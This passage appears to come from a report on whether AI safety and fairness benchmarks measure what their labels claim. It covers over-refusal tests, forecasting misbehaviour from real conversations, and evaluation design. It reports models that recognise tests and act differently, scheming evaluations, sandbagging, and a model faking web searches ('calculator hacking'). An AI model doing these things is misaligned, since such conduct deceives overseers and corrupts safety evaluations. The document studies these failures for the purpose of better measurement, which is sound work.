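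DecodingTrust-Fair comes from *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad set of trustworthiness tests. Each prompt describes a person by attributes such as age, education, sex and race, and the model has to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the version that Desai and colleagues used, the score is the gap between groups in the share of people the model classes as high earners, whether or not those predictions are correct.

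Suppose 30% of the men and 10% of the women in the data earn that much. A model that classifies everyone correctly has a gap of 20 percentage points, while one that always answers "no" has no gap and gets a perfect score. Knowledge of how incomes differ lowers a model's fairness score, which would explain the benchmark's *negative* correlation with knowledge tests.

COMPL-AI uses a milder version. Guldimann and colleagues average this gap with a measure of how much error rates differ between the groups, then subtract the result from 1. The perfectly accurate model would score 0.90, since its error rate is zero for every group. The model that always answers "no" would still score higher, at 1. Someone who thinks fairness means equal outcomes could defend that ranking, but a buyer who reads "absence of discrimination" may not expect it.

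The case against BBQ-accuracy is stronger than the one against DecodingTrust-Fair. Earlier researchers had noticed the link between BBQ and reasoning in other data, so Desai and colleagues were testing an existing idea. They chose to test DecodingTrust-Fair against knowledge after seeing a high correlation in their own table, and a test on the same data was likely to confirm it. "Reasoning" may also be too specific a name for what BBQ-accuracy measures, because reasoning and knowledge tests rank models in much the same way. The data are equally consistent with BBQ-accuracy measuring general capability.

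### Refusal and over-refusal

The labels "refusal" and "over-refusal" did much better. Refusal tests reward models for declining harmful requests, while over-refusal tests check whether models also decline harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest, for example, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. Desai and colleagues scored the safe prompts as a test of over-refusal and the unsafe ones as a test of refusal.

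The two parts of XSTest, one for refusing and one for not over-refusing, share an origin, a format and a judge, so any effect of the method should make their scores more alike. But across all the benchmarks with these two labels, the average correlation was −0.42, so models that did well at refusing tended to do badly at not over-refusing. Another over-refusal test, OR-Bench, was also far closer to tests with its own label than to tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

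This is good discriminant evidence, with some limits. The large gain from separate traits, 0.062, probably comes partly from the arithmetic, because a single trait that raises scores on both tests cannot describe tests whose scores move in opposite directions. A single tendency towards caution could explain much of both results. All three over-refusal benchmarks also use free-form answers and the same judge model, so these data cannot show whether they would agree with a test in another format.

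Safety tests can measure something distinct from capability and from what other safety tests measure. Researchers designed over-refusal tests by starting with a specific fault that existing tests rewarded, then writing prompts to which models with and without that fault would respond differently.

### Objections

Weak agreement does not prove that any test is bad. Bias may have many aspects, as the six meanings of "equitable" suggest, and good tests of different aspects need not agree. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this. If it is the right explanation, it gives more reason to doubt the shared label than the tests. A publisher could still add up the results, but only as a formative index.

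The researchers also chose which tests to group together. Their "bias" group includes DecodingTrust-Fair, which penalises any gap between groups of people, and a benchmark that rewards models for treating groups differently when there is good reason to. Agreement between these two would be surprising. Under the second benchmark's published instructions, models also had to ignore protected characteristics, which may have distorted the result. The "unsafe behaviour" group is just as mixed, combining tests of knowledge about weapons with tests of flattery. Narrower labels might well show better agreement, and others can check this because Desai and colleagues publish the phrase on which they based each assignment. But buyers also see these tests under broad labels, and the study is fairly good evidence of how informative such labels are.

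General ability complicates the comparisons in another way. Suppose two reasoning tests correlate 0.70 with each other and each correlates 0.80 with general ability. The correlation that remains after allowing for general ability is

(0.70 − 0.80 × 0.80)/(1 − 0.80²) = 0.06/0.36

or about 0.17, so nearly all the agreement came from general ability. Desai and colleagues did not make this adjustment, and they list it as future work. It could change their results for capability tests considerably. It would not rescue the bias tests, because a general factor that helped with all of them would have made them agree *more*.

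Random error, by contrast, makes tests seem to agree less than they do. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are each test's correlation with a repeat of itself. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compared scores that different organisations had published for the same measurement. The scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of comparable cases. With up to 1,000 questions per benchmark, sampling error is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement that Desai and colleagues found, but differences in set-up between publishers would add to it.

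Sampling error alone can hide agreement between small probes. Suppose systems' true pass rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Two probes of five independent prompts each would correlate at only about 0.45, even if they measured the same thing. With 100 prompts each, the correlation would be about 0.94. Runs at Promptfoo's default of five prompts are therefore too small to show whether its probes agree.

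The most basic objection is that these figures all describe differences between models, while most people who use a suite want to know about one system. Two tests could rank 53 models identically and both be far too lenient. If every model passes a sound test, a buyer learns nothing from its correlation with other tests, even though the passes may be genuine. Correlations across models can give reason to doubt a label, but not to conclude that the maintenance assistant is equitable.

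Within these limits, the findings are fairly stable. Desai and colleagues repeated nine of their main comparisons on the 27 models released before October 2024 and on the 26 released later. Eight held in both groups, and the ninth went in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant. The gap in agreement between capability and safety labels was 0.38 among the newer models and 0.21 among the older ones. Replacing the default judge model on four benchmarks changed no result by more than 0.06. The study includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small version of GPT-5, but no models from the GPT-6 family and no tests of agents that work over many steps.

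### Mixing such tests under one name

Both BBQ and the DecodingTrust income test count towards COMPL-AI's fairness score. If a more capable model does better on one and worse on the other, the two changes can cancel out. For example, a weak model might score 0.70 on BBQ and 0.95 on the income test, while a stronger one scores 0.90 and 0.75. Both would average 0.825 despite differing widely on each test, possibly for reasons that have little to do with prejudice. These opposite effects of capability may partly explain why Qwen1.5-72B's two fairness results in COMPL-AI were so far apart.

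In Promptfoo's bundles, which Desai and colleagues did not test, a language model writes the prompts for all five headings and a judge model grades many of the answers. A buyer who compares ten systems might find that those with good results under "Equitable" also do well under "Responsible". This could be because careful developers get both right, or because the judge model gives higher grades to certain writing styles. The suite has no second test format that would distinguish the two explanations. A publisher could add one by giving each system matched pairs of job applications and comparing its decisions with simple arithmetic instead of a judge model.

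Over-refusal tests would reveal a system that passes red-team probes by refusing everything, but only if the publisher reports over-refusal scores separately from refusal scores. If the publisher averaged the two scores equally, that system would get 50%, and so would one that refuses nothing.

A publisher who wants to keep several probes under one heading can check whether they belong together. Campbell and Fiske think that agreement between two clearly different methods is enough to show convergence, but that nobody can show that a trait is distinct from all others. The publisher therefore has to choose the other traits that the probes are most likely to be measuring instead, which for these suites would include general capability and a tendency to refuse. The original study took about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end AI chips, but Desai and colleagues have released the models' answers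 and scores, so a publisher could run its own probes on some of the same models and compare the results with relatively little computing.

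## Whether scores predict what happens in use

Two test suites could agree about every AI system and both be wrong about how those systems behave in use. Predictive evidence shows that test scores are related to what happens when people use a system. To gather it, a publisher would score several systems before release, record what each one does in use, and check whether systems with lower scores caused more problems. Virginia Apgar checked her score for newborn babies in a similar way.

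### Choosing an outcome

The publisher first has to decide what counts as trouble. The table lists some possibilities for the maintenance assistant and for the model that selects which travel claims to hold.

| Kind of outcome | Maintenance assistant ("Reliable") | Claims model ("Equitable") |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in a realistic trial | Wrong answers to a sample of logged questions | Decisions on past claims that inspectors have fully checked |
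| Behaviour in service | Wrong answers to working mechanics | Share of sound claims held, by age group |
| Effects on people | Repeated repairs, injuries | Debts that staff run up while they wait |

Effects on people matter most, but they depend on more than the software. A mechanic who notices a wrong torque figure prevents a bad repair, so a careful workshop could have few accidents even with a poor assistant. The software's behaviour in use depends less on other factors, but it can be hard to observe. If the pay office inspects only the claims it holds, it can't work out what share of all sound claims it held, because it doesn't know how many of the released claims were sound. To estimate that share, it would also have to inspect a random sample of the released claims.

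The result that a test of "equitable" should predict also depends on which meaning of the word the publisher has chosen. A test could predict equal outcomes well but equal error rates badly.

### Gender bias in short answers and longer texts

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compares a standard test of gender bias with three everyday writing tasks. The test gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and measures the probability that the next word is male ("he") or female ("she"). The researchers used 40 occupations, half mostly male and half mostly female. For the writing tasks, models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, short profiles of imaginary product users ("personas"), and paragraphs for people learning English. Each model wrote at least 30 texts per occupation and task, and the researchers classified each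 text as about a man or a woman by its pronouns.

They scored both kinds of test with three metrics. For each occupation, let m be the male share and f the female share. Neutrality is the average of |m − f|, and skew is the average of m − f. Stereotype is the average difference between the share for the gender that dominates the occupation and the share for the other gender. A model that makes every nurse a woman and every mechanic a man scores 1 for neutrality, 0 for skew and 1 for stereotype. A model that makes everybody a man scores 1, 1 and 0.

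Three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM took both kinds of test. GPT-4 and Mixtral did only the writing tasks, because their providers did not supply next-word probabilities. The table shows how well the standard test's ranking of these seven Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM models matched their ranking on each writing task.

| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
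| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation is 0.12. A developer who used the standard test to pick the least biased of the three Llama 2 models would have been right in three of the nine comparisons, the same as picking at random. Across all seven models, the model that scored as least biased on the standard test was never the least biased on the matching writing task. If the nine comparisons were independent, random picks would do that badly about a quarter of the time.

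These results neither establish the link nor rule it out. With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study would usually miss a moderate link. The rule for choosing a winner is also odd for skew, because the lowest score wins even if it is negative. A model that made everybody a woman would count as the least biased.

The writing tasks barely agreed with one another either, with average correlations of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18 for the three pairs, so no single test could have predicted all of them well. Gender bias in a model's writing may depend so much on the task that a publisher of children's stories has to test the model on writing stories. When Lum and colleagues tried ten versions of each prompt on the Llama 2 models, the standard test still had little relation to the writing tasks.

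The study covers one kind of bias in models that are now several generations old. It also compares short text with longer text, which does not directly measure harm. Nobody checked whether hearing the stories changed children's ideas about which jobs were open to them.

### Bias across kinds of work

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of uses, scoring eight models for fairness on 12 datasets from nine areas, including medicine, law, recruitment, education and translation. Scores ran from 0 (least fair) to 1 (fairest). Models that did well in one area often did badly in another. GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 for film recommendations but 0.10 on a mental-health dataset, and a small Llama model scored 0.87 in education but 0.16 for recommendations.

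One of the 12 datasets is BBQ, the multiple-choice bias benchmark that developers often report, which allows a rough check of how well BBQ predicts the rest. GPT-4.1 came second on BBQ but fifth on the whole set. Mekky and colleagues attribute the drop to their weighting, which counts severe harms three times as heavily as mild ones, but their "unweighted" column contains only the BBQ scores. Averaging all 12 datasets without weights also puts GPT-4.1 fifth, with 49 points out of 100, compared with 48 when the weights are applied.

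Across the eight models, the BBQ ranking has a correlation of 0.69 with the ranking on the average of the other 11 datasets. This correlation comes from the gap between three small Llama models and the other five, and among those five it is zero. A buyer choosing between the five would have learned little from BBQ except that Claude 4, which ranked first on both, did well. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the other 11 datasets are also tests, not records from hospitals or employers.

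### Forecasts from real conversations

Tests built from real conversations can predict how a model will behave in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), which OpenAI published in June 2026, reports a study of about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. A grader model then checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or lying about using a tool. After the new model's release, the same grader checked its real conversations.

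Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so repeating the previous model's rates would probably have produced a high correlation too. Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is harder. Among rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, got it right in seven of 13, about as often as a coin toss would. Suites made of hostile prompts, including Promptfoo's, may have the same weakness, though the study did not run Promptfoo's probes.

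For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The worst miss concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product, and engineers can probably reduce those differences.

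Using the same grader for both the forecast and the outcome is another weakness. If the grader fails to recognise some kind of deception, it will miss it both before and after release, and the two rates will still agree. This is the method effect that Campbell and Fiske described. A stronger check would have people, or at least a different grader, label the real conversations.

Outsiders can't see private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were within roughly a factor of three of the real rates on average. Their rankings of the models on each kind of misbehaviour had an average correlation of 0.57 with the rankings from real use. But the errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of failure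 connected with agents' work. Old chats would therefore be a better basis for testing an assistant that answers questions than for testing an agent that orders parts.

Sheahan and Carroll also found some support for artificial tests. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, generates long conversations designed to draw out serious misconduct. Its ranking of 11 models put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order as a ranking based on WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know whether the two rankings reflect a real tendency to misbehave or just the general quality of the models.

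### The system tested and the system in service

A test can also predict badly because it was run on a slightly different system from the one people use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's chat window with the programming interface through which other software reaches OpenAI's models. Turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and on one benchmark it reversed whether the chat window or the programming interface did better. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores only because filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Those scores are fair for customers whose requests go through the same filters, but they don't measure how safe the models are without them.

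Retraining can change a system in ways that benchmarks miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models that became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, after developers trained them to sound warm. Their benchmark scores were still similar to those of more reliable models. The report also cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results gave some unsafe or ambiguous replies across more than 300,000 real interactions. This is weaker evidence, because even an excellent model would probably make some mistakes in so many interactions. Showing that the benchmarks failed to predict these mistakes would require comparing how often models with higher and lower scores made them.

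A Singapore pilot, described in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, tested complete applications. It matched 17 organisations that were using generative AI, or about to, with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers mostly used data written for the specific application. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check applications open to the public for harmful content. These choices reflect practitioners' judgement about which tests would be informative. The pilot's summary describes how the firms tested but does not compare their scores with later failures. There was little time to do so, because the pilot launched in February 2025 and its results came out on 29 May, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*.

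In 12 of the 17 applications, a person was involved and might catch an error before it did damage. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that the testing firms and their clients also hoped for standards under which two testers of the same system would reach the same result. A score that depends heavily on who runs the test can't predict much about the system.

Some toolmakers state that users must gather this evidence themselves. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) introduces SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing the safety of models where no suitable benchmark is available. Its example is a Norwegian public agency. According to the paper, the score does not prove that a model is safe to use in Norwegian public services, and the agency would have to establish this itself.

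### The missing link to harm

Rismani and colleagues distinguish a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to harm, from the harm people experience. The HONEST score, one of the measures in their review, is the share of a model's completed sentences that contain offensive language. Offensive sentences are a hazard, but the score doesn't record who read them or what effect they had.

The reviewers found that nobody had traced a measure of a single component to users' harm. This is good evidence that researchers who propose measures rarely check them against harm, but it isn't evidence that the measures fail to predict harm, because a link that nobody has looked for may still exist. The reviewers included only peer-reviewed studies that proposed a measure, so they could have missed follow-up studies in medical journals or companies' own records.

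Some scores also measure harm more directly than others. If a lender always follows its model's decisions, the share of qualified women the model rejects is very nearly the share who are harmed. How often the same model completes sentences with stereotypes is a much less direct measure of harm.

Rare harms are expensive to study. If one system harms somebody in one conversation out of 10,000 and another does so in two out of 10,000, a researcher would need about 235,000 conversations with each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The researcher would also need some way of finding out what happened to the people afterwards. A publisher who can't afford such a study can still reasonably claim to measure a hazard.

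### Weighting failures by how often people ask

Yu and colleagues propose a cheaper way to bring test results closer to use. They multiply the failure rate for each kind of request by how often people make such requests:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, taking refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and request shares from WildChat. Two results in their main table don't match the inputs. For violence and extremism, the printed refusal rate of 0.806 and share of 0.0079 give about 0.0015, but the table has 0.0115. For sexual content, 0.848 and 0.0593 give about 0.009, but the table has 0.0012. A fuller table in their appendix shows that the refusal rates and results for these two rows are swapped in the main table. The corrected figures are as follows.

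| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Estimated frequency of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| Hate or toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 |
| Violence or extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 0.0115 |

The refusal rates are all above 80%, but the estimated frequency for sexual content is about ten times that for violence and a thousand times that for self-harm.

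The weighting preserves the ranking of models within one kind of request, but not for the total, contrary to what Yu and colleagues say. Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of requests on average across the four kinds, and Llama 3 8B refused 83%. But Llama ranks ahead after weighting because it refused more of the sexual requests. Its weighted failures add up to about 0.014, compared with about 0.020 for Opus.

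The estimates are rough. The refusal rates come from prompts that a model should refuse, but some real requests about sex or violence are acceptable, so multiplying the two figures probably overstates the number of failures. The estimates also don't account for severity, and one bad reply to a suicidal person may matter more than many unwanted love scenes.

In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, the same researchers also accounted for severity and the number of users. On scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the required standard 12.5% of the time. Yet the researchers estimated the potential harm from gpt-5.6-sol at about 14 times that from claude-sonnet-5, mainly because they assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of users and Claude had 3%. A health agency could use this estimate to decide which company to approach first. But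 it would be a poor score for "reliable", because a chatbot's estimated harm would fall if teenagers moved to another chatbot, even if the software stayed the same.

### Models that recognise a test

Predicting a system's behaviour in use from a test is harder if the system behaves differently when it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from ordinary use or from an evaluation. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of the simulations built from real conversations. The clues in the traditional tests were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions.

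A model that can recognize a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. In about 27% of runs testing for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developers don't want, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations and never in the tests of ability. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of the evaluation group Apollo Research and of OpenAI, report that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some tests of whether models behave as intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models in experiments have sometimes performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere, so scores can be too low as well as too high.

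A simple formula shows how large the distortion could be. Let t be the share of test prompts that a model recognises, c its failure rate on those prompts, and b its failure rate when it takes the situation to be real. The measured rate is

t × c + (1 − t) × b

If a model recognises 95% of the prompts as a test and fails on 1% of those, but fails 4% of the time on the rest and in real use, its measured failure rate would be 1.15%. Running more of the same prompts would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 4%. The ranking could be wrong too, because a rival that fails 3% of the time whether or not it recognises the test would score worse despite failing less often in real use.

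The risk that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test probably varies between Promptfoo's probes. Such a model might hold back from taking unauthorised actions, which would improve its result under "Governable". Recognising that a question about a torque figure is a test won't help a model that doesn't know the figure, though it might answer more cautiously. A tester could get some idea of the risk by mixing the probes' prompts with real questions from the system's logs and asking the model to tell them apart.

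Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because the tester has to imitate the tools as well as the conversation. Williams and colleagues had one model simulate the tools another model used, drawing on about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's staff. At first, a third model that compared real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had the original records, a matching copy of the code, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An organisation that tests its own agent may have all of these resources, but an outside tester usually won't.

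## What evidence would justify the label

A coverage check, a comparison with other tests and a trial in real use each support one part of the claim that a system is reliable. Someone still has to combine this evidence and decide what the result should be called. Many researchers who publish AI tests leave out some of the evidence.

### Current practice

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. (Their paper, *Measuring what Matters*, shares its title with a separate review of ethics measures by Rismani and colleagues.) Twenty-nine experts recorded how each article defined its subject, tested it and justified the test.

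| What the article did | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others on similar subjects | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

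The top two figures are less reassuring than they look. Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of concepts that people define in many ways or can't define clearly, such as "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all articles had a widely accepted definition. The standard for evidence of validity was also low, since an article could meet it by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs did.

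The exact percentages are a little uncertain because when two experts coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also covers only peer-reviewed research, so it leaves out commercial suites such as Promptfoo's.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist. Benchmark makers should define what they are measuring, say what they leave out, and measure the components separately. They should stop other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score. The test items should represent the full range of relevant tasks. If the items come from an older dataset, the makers should explain its weaknesses. They should also check whether any items have leaked into models' training data, report the sample size and uncertainty, study models' errors, and explain why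 the results support the claim.

As a demonstration, they applied the checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but they want more explanation of how such problems relate to logical reasoning in general. The same answers therefore justify the label "school mathematics" better than the label "reasoning".

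### Official guidance and reporting

In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but they may be particularly useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money.

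One of the nine practices in the NIST AI 800-2 draft is to report "qualified claims". Princeton University's comment on the draft suggests one relevant qualification, that nobody should present a single run as proof of reliable capability. The Box Commons, which promotes credentials for AI agents, points out in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that the draft addresses technical staff and doesn't discuss certification. Insurers and other non-specialists also act on test results, and they are the most likely to rely on a one-word label.

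The fullest official advice on constructs is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The document tells testers to define what they are measuring before they start, and to record whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, is only related to it in concept, or predicts some outcome. If software grades the answers, testers should compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample. Several of the document's instructions repeat the checklist by Bean and colleagues almost word for word.

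The network also warns that deciding to automate can push testers towards whatever a machine can easily score. Promptfoo's "Traceable" bundle may be an example, since a judge model can detect an invented source much more easily than it can assess what staff understand.

The network wrote this advice for tests of capability and explicitly excluded red-teaming and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. This gap affects most labelled suites, though the advice on definitions and grading would suit the excluded tests just as well.

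NIST (2026) released another draft, AI 200-2, in August. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, an organisation following the draft's method, TEVV-Athlon, states its own objectives before deciding what to measure. A buyer of a labelled suite has to start with measurements the publisher has already chosen and work out which objectives they serve.

Civil-rights groups also think the choice of what to measure matters most. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), signed by the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations, describes the alliance's test of whether language models steer homebuyers by race. The alliance applied NIST's draft guidance to this test and found that the decisions with the highest stakes came at the start, in defining what to measure and why. The test's automated scoring also missed invented content and faulty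 prompt templates, which staff found by reading the raw data.

Readers can check a publisher's choices only if the publisher reports them. Evaluation Cards, the system that Reuel and colleagues built, gathers published results into a common record and traces each score to its source. For a model's score of 0.994 on MATH, it lists the organisation that ran the test, the benchmark version, the subset of problems and the scoring rule. A similar record for "Reliable: 97%" would list the probes, prompts and judge used.

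Across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. For the typical benchmark, an automated search found only 10.7% of the documentation it looked for, though it may have missed some that exists. Complete records wouldn't make a test valid, but outsiders can hardly examine its validity without them.

### A worked argument for "reliable"

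Suppose a city benefits office puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about housing support, such as who qualifies, which documents to bring and when a form is due. Claimants can also log in and ask how their application is going. The supplier wants to call the assistant "reliable".

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) proposes that evaluators begin by deciding whether their claim is about a criterion or a construct, and then state the claim explicitly. A criterion is something that people can observe fairly directly, and most of what the office needs to know is of this kind. The supplier and the office could agree on the following meaning of "reliable":

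*Over the next six months, at most 2% of the assistant's answers to claimants will contain an error or omission that could cost someone money or a deadline, and known kinds of attack will not reveal another claimant's data.*

The 2% is the office's choice. The claim then depends on eight premises, which roughly follow the steps from score to decision in Kane's method. The table shows how the office could test each premise and what the supplier could still say if that premise failed.

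| Premise | Evidence to collect | Result that supports it | Result that defeats it | Weaker label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a failure is | Caseworkers and independent advisers separately grade the same 200 answers | They agree on 195 | They split on 40, mostly over answers that omit the right to appeal | "Follows the office's rulebook" |
| The grading is accurate | Caseworkers regrade all the judge model's fails and a random sample of its passes | The judge misses very few failures | The judge misses half of the wrong deadlines | "Few failures flagged by this judge" |
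| The questions are like claimants' questions | A comparison of the test questions with the office's call and email logs | Topics, languages and wording match | The supplier wrote the questions from the rulebook | "No failures found on these probes" |
| At most 2% of answers to such questions fail | 1,000 questions drawn at random from the logs | 12 failures or fewer | 29 failures or more | The measured rate, such as "wrong on 3.5% of sampled questions" |
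| Results carry over to live use | A pilot in which caseworkers check 1,000 live answers | A failure rate close to the test's | 6% of answers fail because claimants leave out facts that matter | "Accurate on complete questions" |
| Performance lasts six months | A rerun after every change to the rules or software, and a monthly sample of live answers | No clear rise in failures | The assistant still quotes last year's income limit | "Accurate when tested", with the date and version |
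| Known attacks do not reveal other people's data | Red-team probes and a human tester, with the log-in feature switched on | No leak in many varied attempts | One leak that a tester can repeat | "Accurate on general questions", with the log-in feature removed |
| A 2% failure rate is good enough | The failure rate of the office's telephone staff, and results for each group of claimants | Telephone staff fail on 4%, and no group does much worse than average | Most of the harm falls on one group | "For drafting replies that a caseworker checks" |

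The limits of 12 and 29 come from the same kind of calculation as the earlier bounds on failure rates. If the 1,000 questions are independent, 12 or fewer failures show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%, and 29 or more show with the same confidence that it is above 2%. A result from 13 to 28 is inconclusive, and the office should test more questions before it accepts or rejects the label. By chance, a good assistant with a true failure rate of 1% would have more than 12 failures about one time in five.

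These limits depend on the grading. If the judge model misses half the failures, 12 recorded failures probably mean about 24 real ones. The office would then have no good reason to think the rate is below 2%, although the reported number would be the same.

An average failure rate below 2% can also hide a serious fault, which is why the last premise covers groups. Suppose 5% of questions are in Spanish, and the assistant fails on 15% of those but only 0.3% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is about 1%, so it would probably pass the test of 1,000 questions while misleading roughly one Spanish speaker in seven. A random sample would contain only about 50 Spanish questions, so the office should add more and report their results separately.

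If a premise fails, the assistant may still be suitable for a more limited role. Princeton University's comment suggests that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for helping a person but not for acting alone. If the assistant does badly in the pilot, caseworkers could still use it to draft replies, but this would require separate evidence that they notice its mistakes.

Promptfoo's "Reliable" bundle would supply some of the evidence about attacks but hardly any for the other seven premises. If the assistant passed every prompt, the supplier could justifiably report "no failures found on these probes", followed by a list of the probes, the number of prompts, the date and the version. The longer claim is true only if all eight premises are true. If the office thought each premise was 90% likely to be true, and they were independent, the chance that all eight were true would be only 43%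 (0.9^8).

### What each use of the label requires

People use test results for different purposes, and some need much less evidence than others.

**Finding faults** requires the least evidence. A developer who wants to repair the assistant only needs to know that the failures are real, and can check by reading them. The heading they are listed under doesn't matter for this purpose.

**Comparing versions** requires the same prompts and grading each time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers always to keep the scoring criteria and graders constant when they compare outputs. This can be difficult because a judge model's provider may withdraw it. NFHA calls this a significant operational problem and wants testers to plan for a replacement.

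Using the same questions also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the assistant's old version fails 10 of 1,000 questions and the new one fails 20, having fixed three of the old failures and added 13. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time, so the developer has good reason to investigate. Promptfoo writes new prompts for each run unless the tester saves the old ones, and new prompts would have made this change harder to detect.

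**Buying** a system requires evidence about the buyer's own use. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025) reports that people tolerate fewer errors from a clinical application than from a customer-service chatbot, so the same score may justify one purchase but not the other. Buyers also need results from someone other than the seller. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark combinations in their records.

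Accredited testers may help justify the label. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a programme that accredits testing firms for 12 months on grounds such as technical competence and financial stability. The assessment doesn't cover later changes or continuous monitoring. A competent tester could also run an irrelevant test, so the buyer still has to check what the test measures.

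**Claiming legal compliance** requires a legal basis that a test publisher can't create alone. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements which that standard covers, but only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. A supplier who relies on this presumption should therefore be able to name the standard and the Journal entry. Passing a commercial suite or scoring high on COMPL-AI has no such legal effect.

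Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that lawmakers expect benchmarks to inform the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. Those requirements were postponed in 2026 and will apply in December 2027 at the earliest. A separate code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold in real conditions) and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

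In *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, Enterprise Singapore describes a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, which it expects to make results easier to reproduce and compare. That would help with comparing versions and suppliers. But a reproducible score for "reliable" could still leave out effectiveness, and an international standard does not by itself confer the EU's presumption of conformity.

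### The dispute over consequences

Messick thought validity also concerns how people use a score. Critics of AI benchmarks similarly argue that a popular test changes the systems it measures and the people who rely on it.

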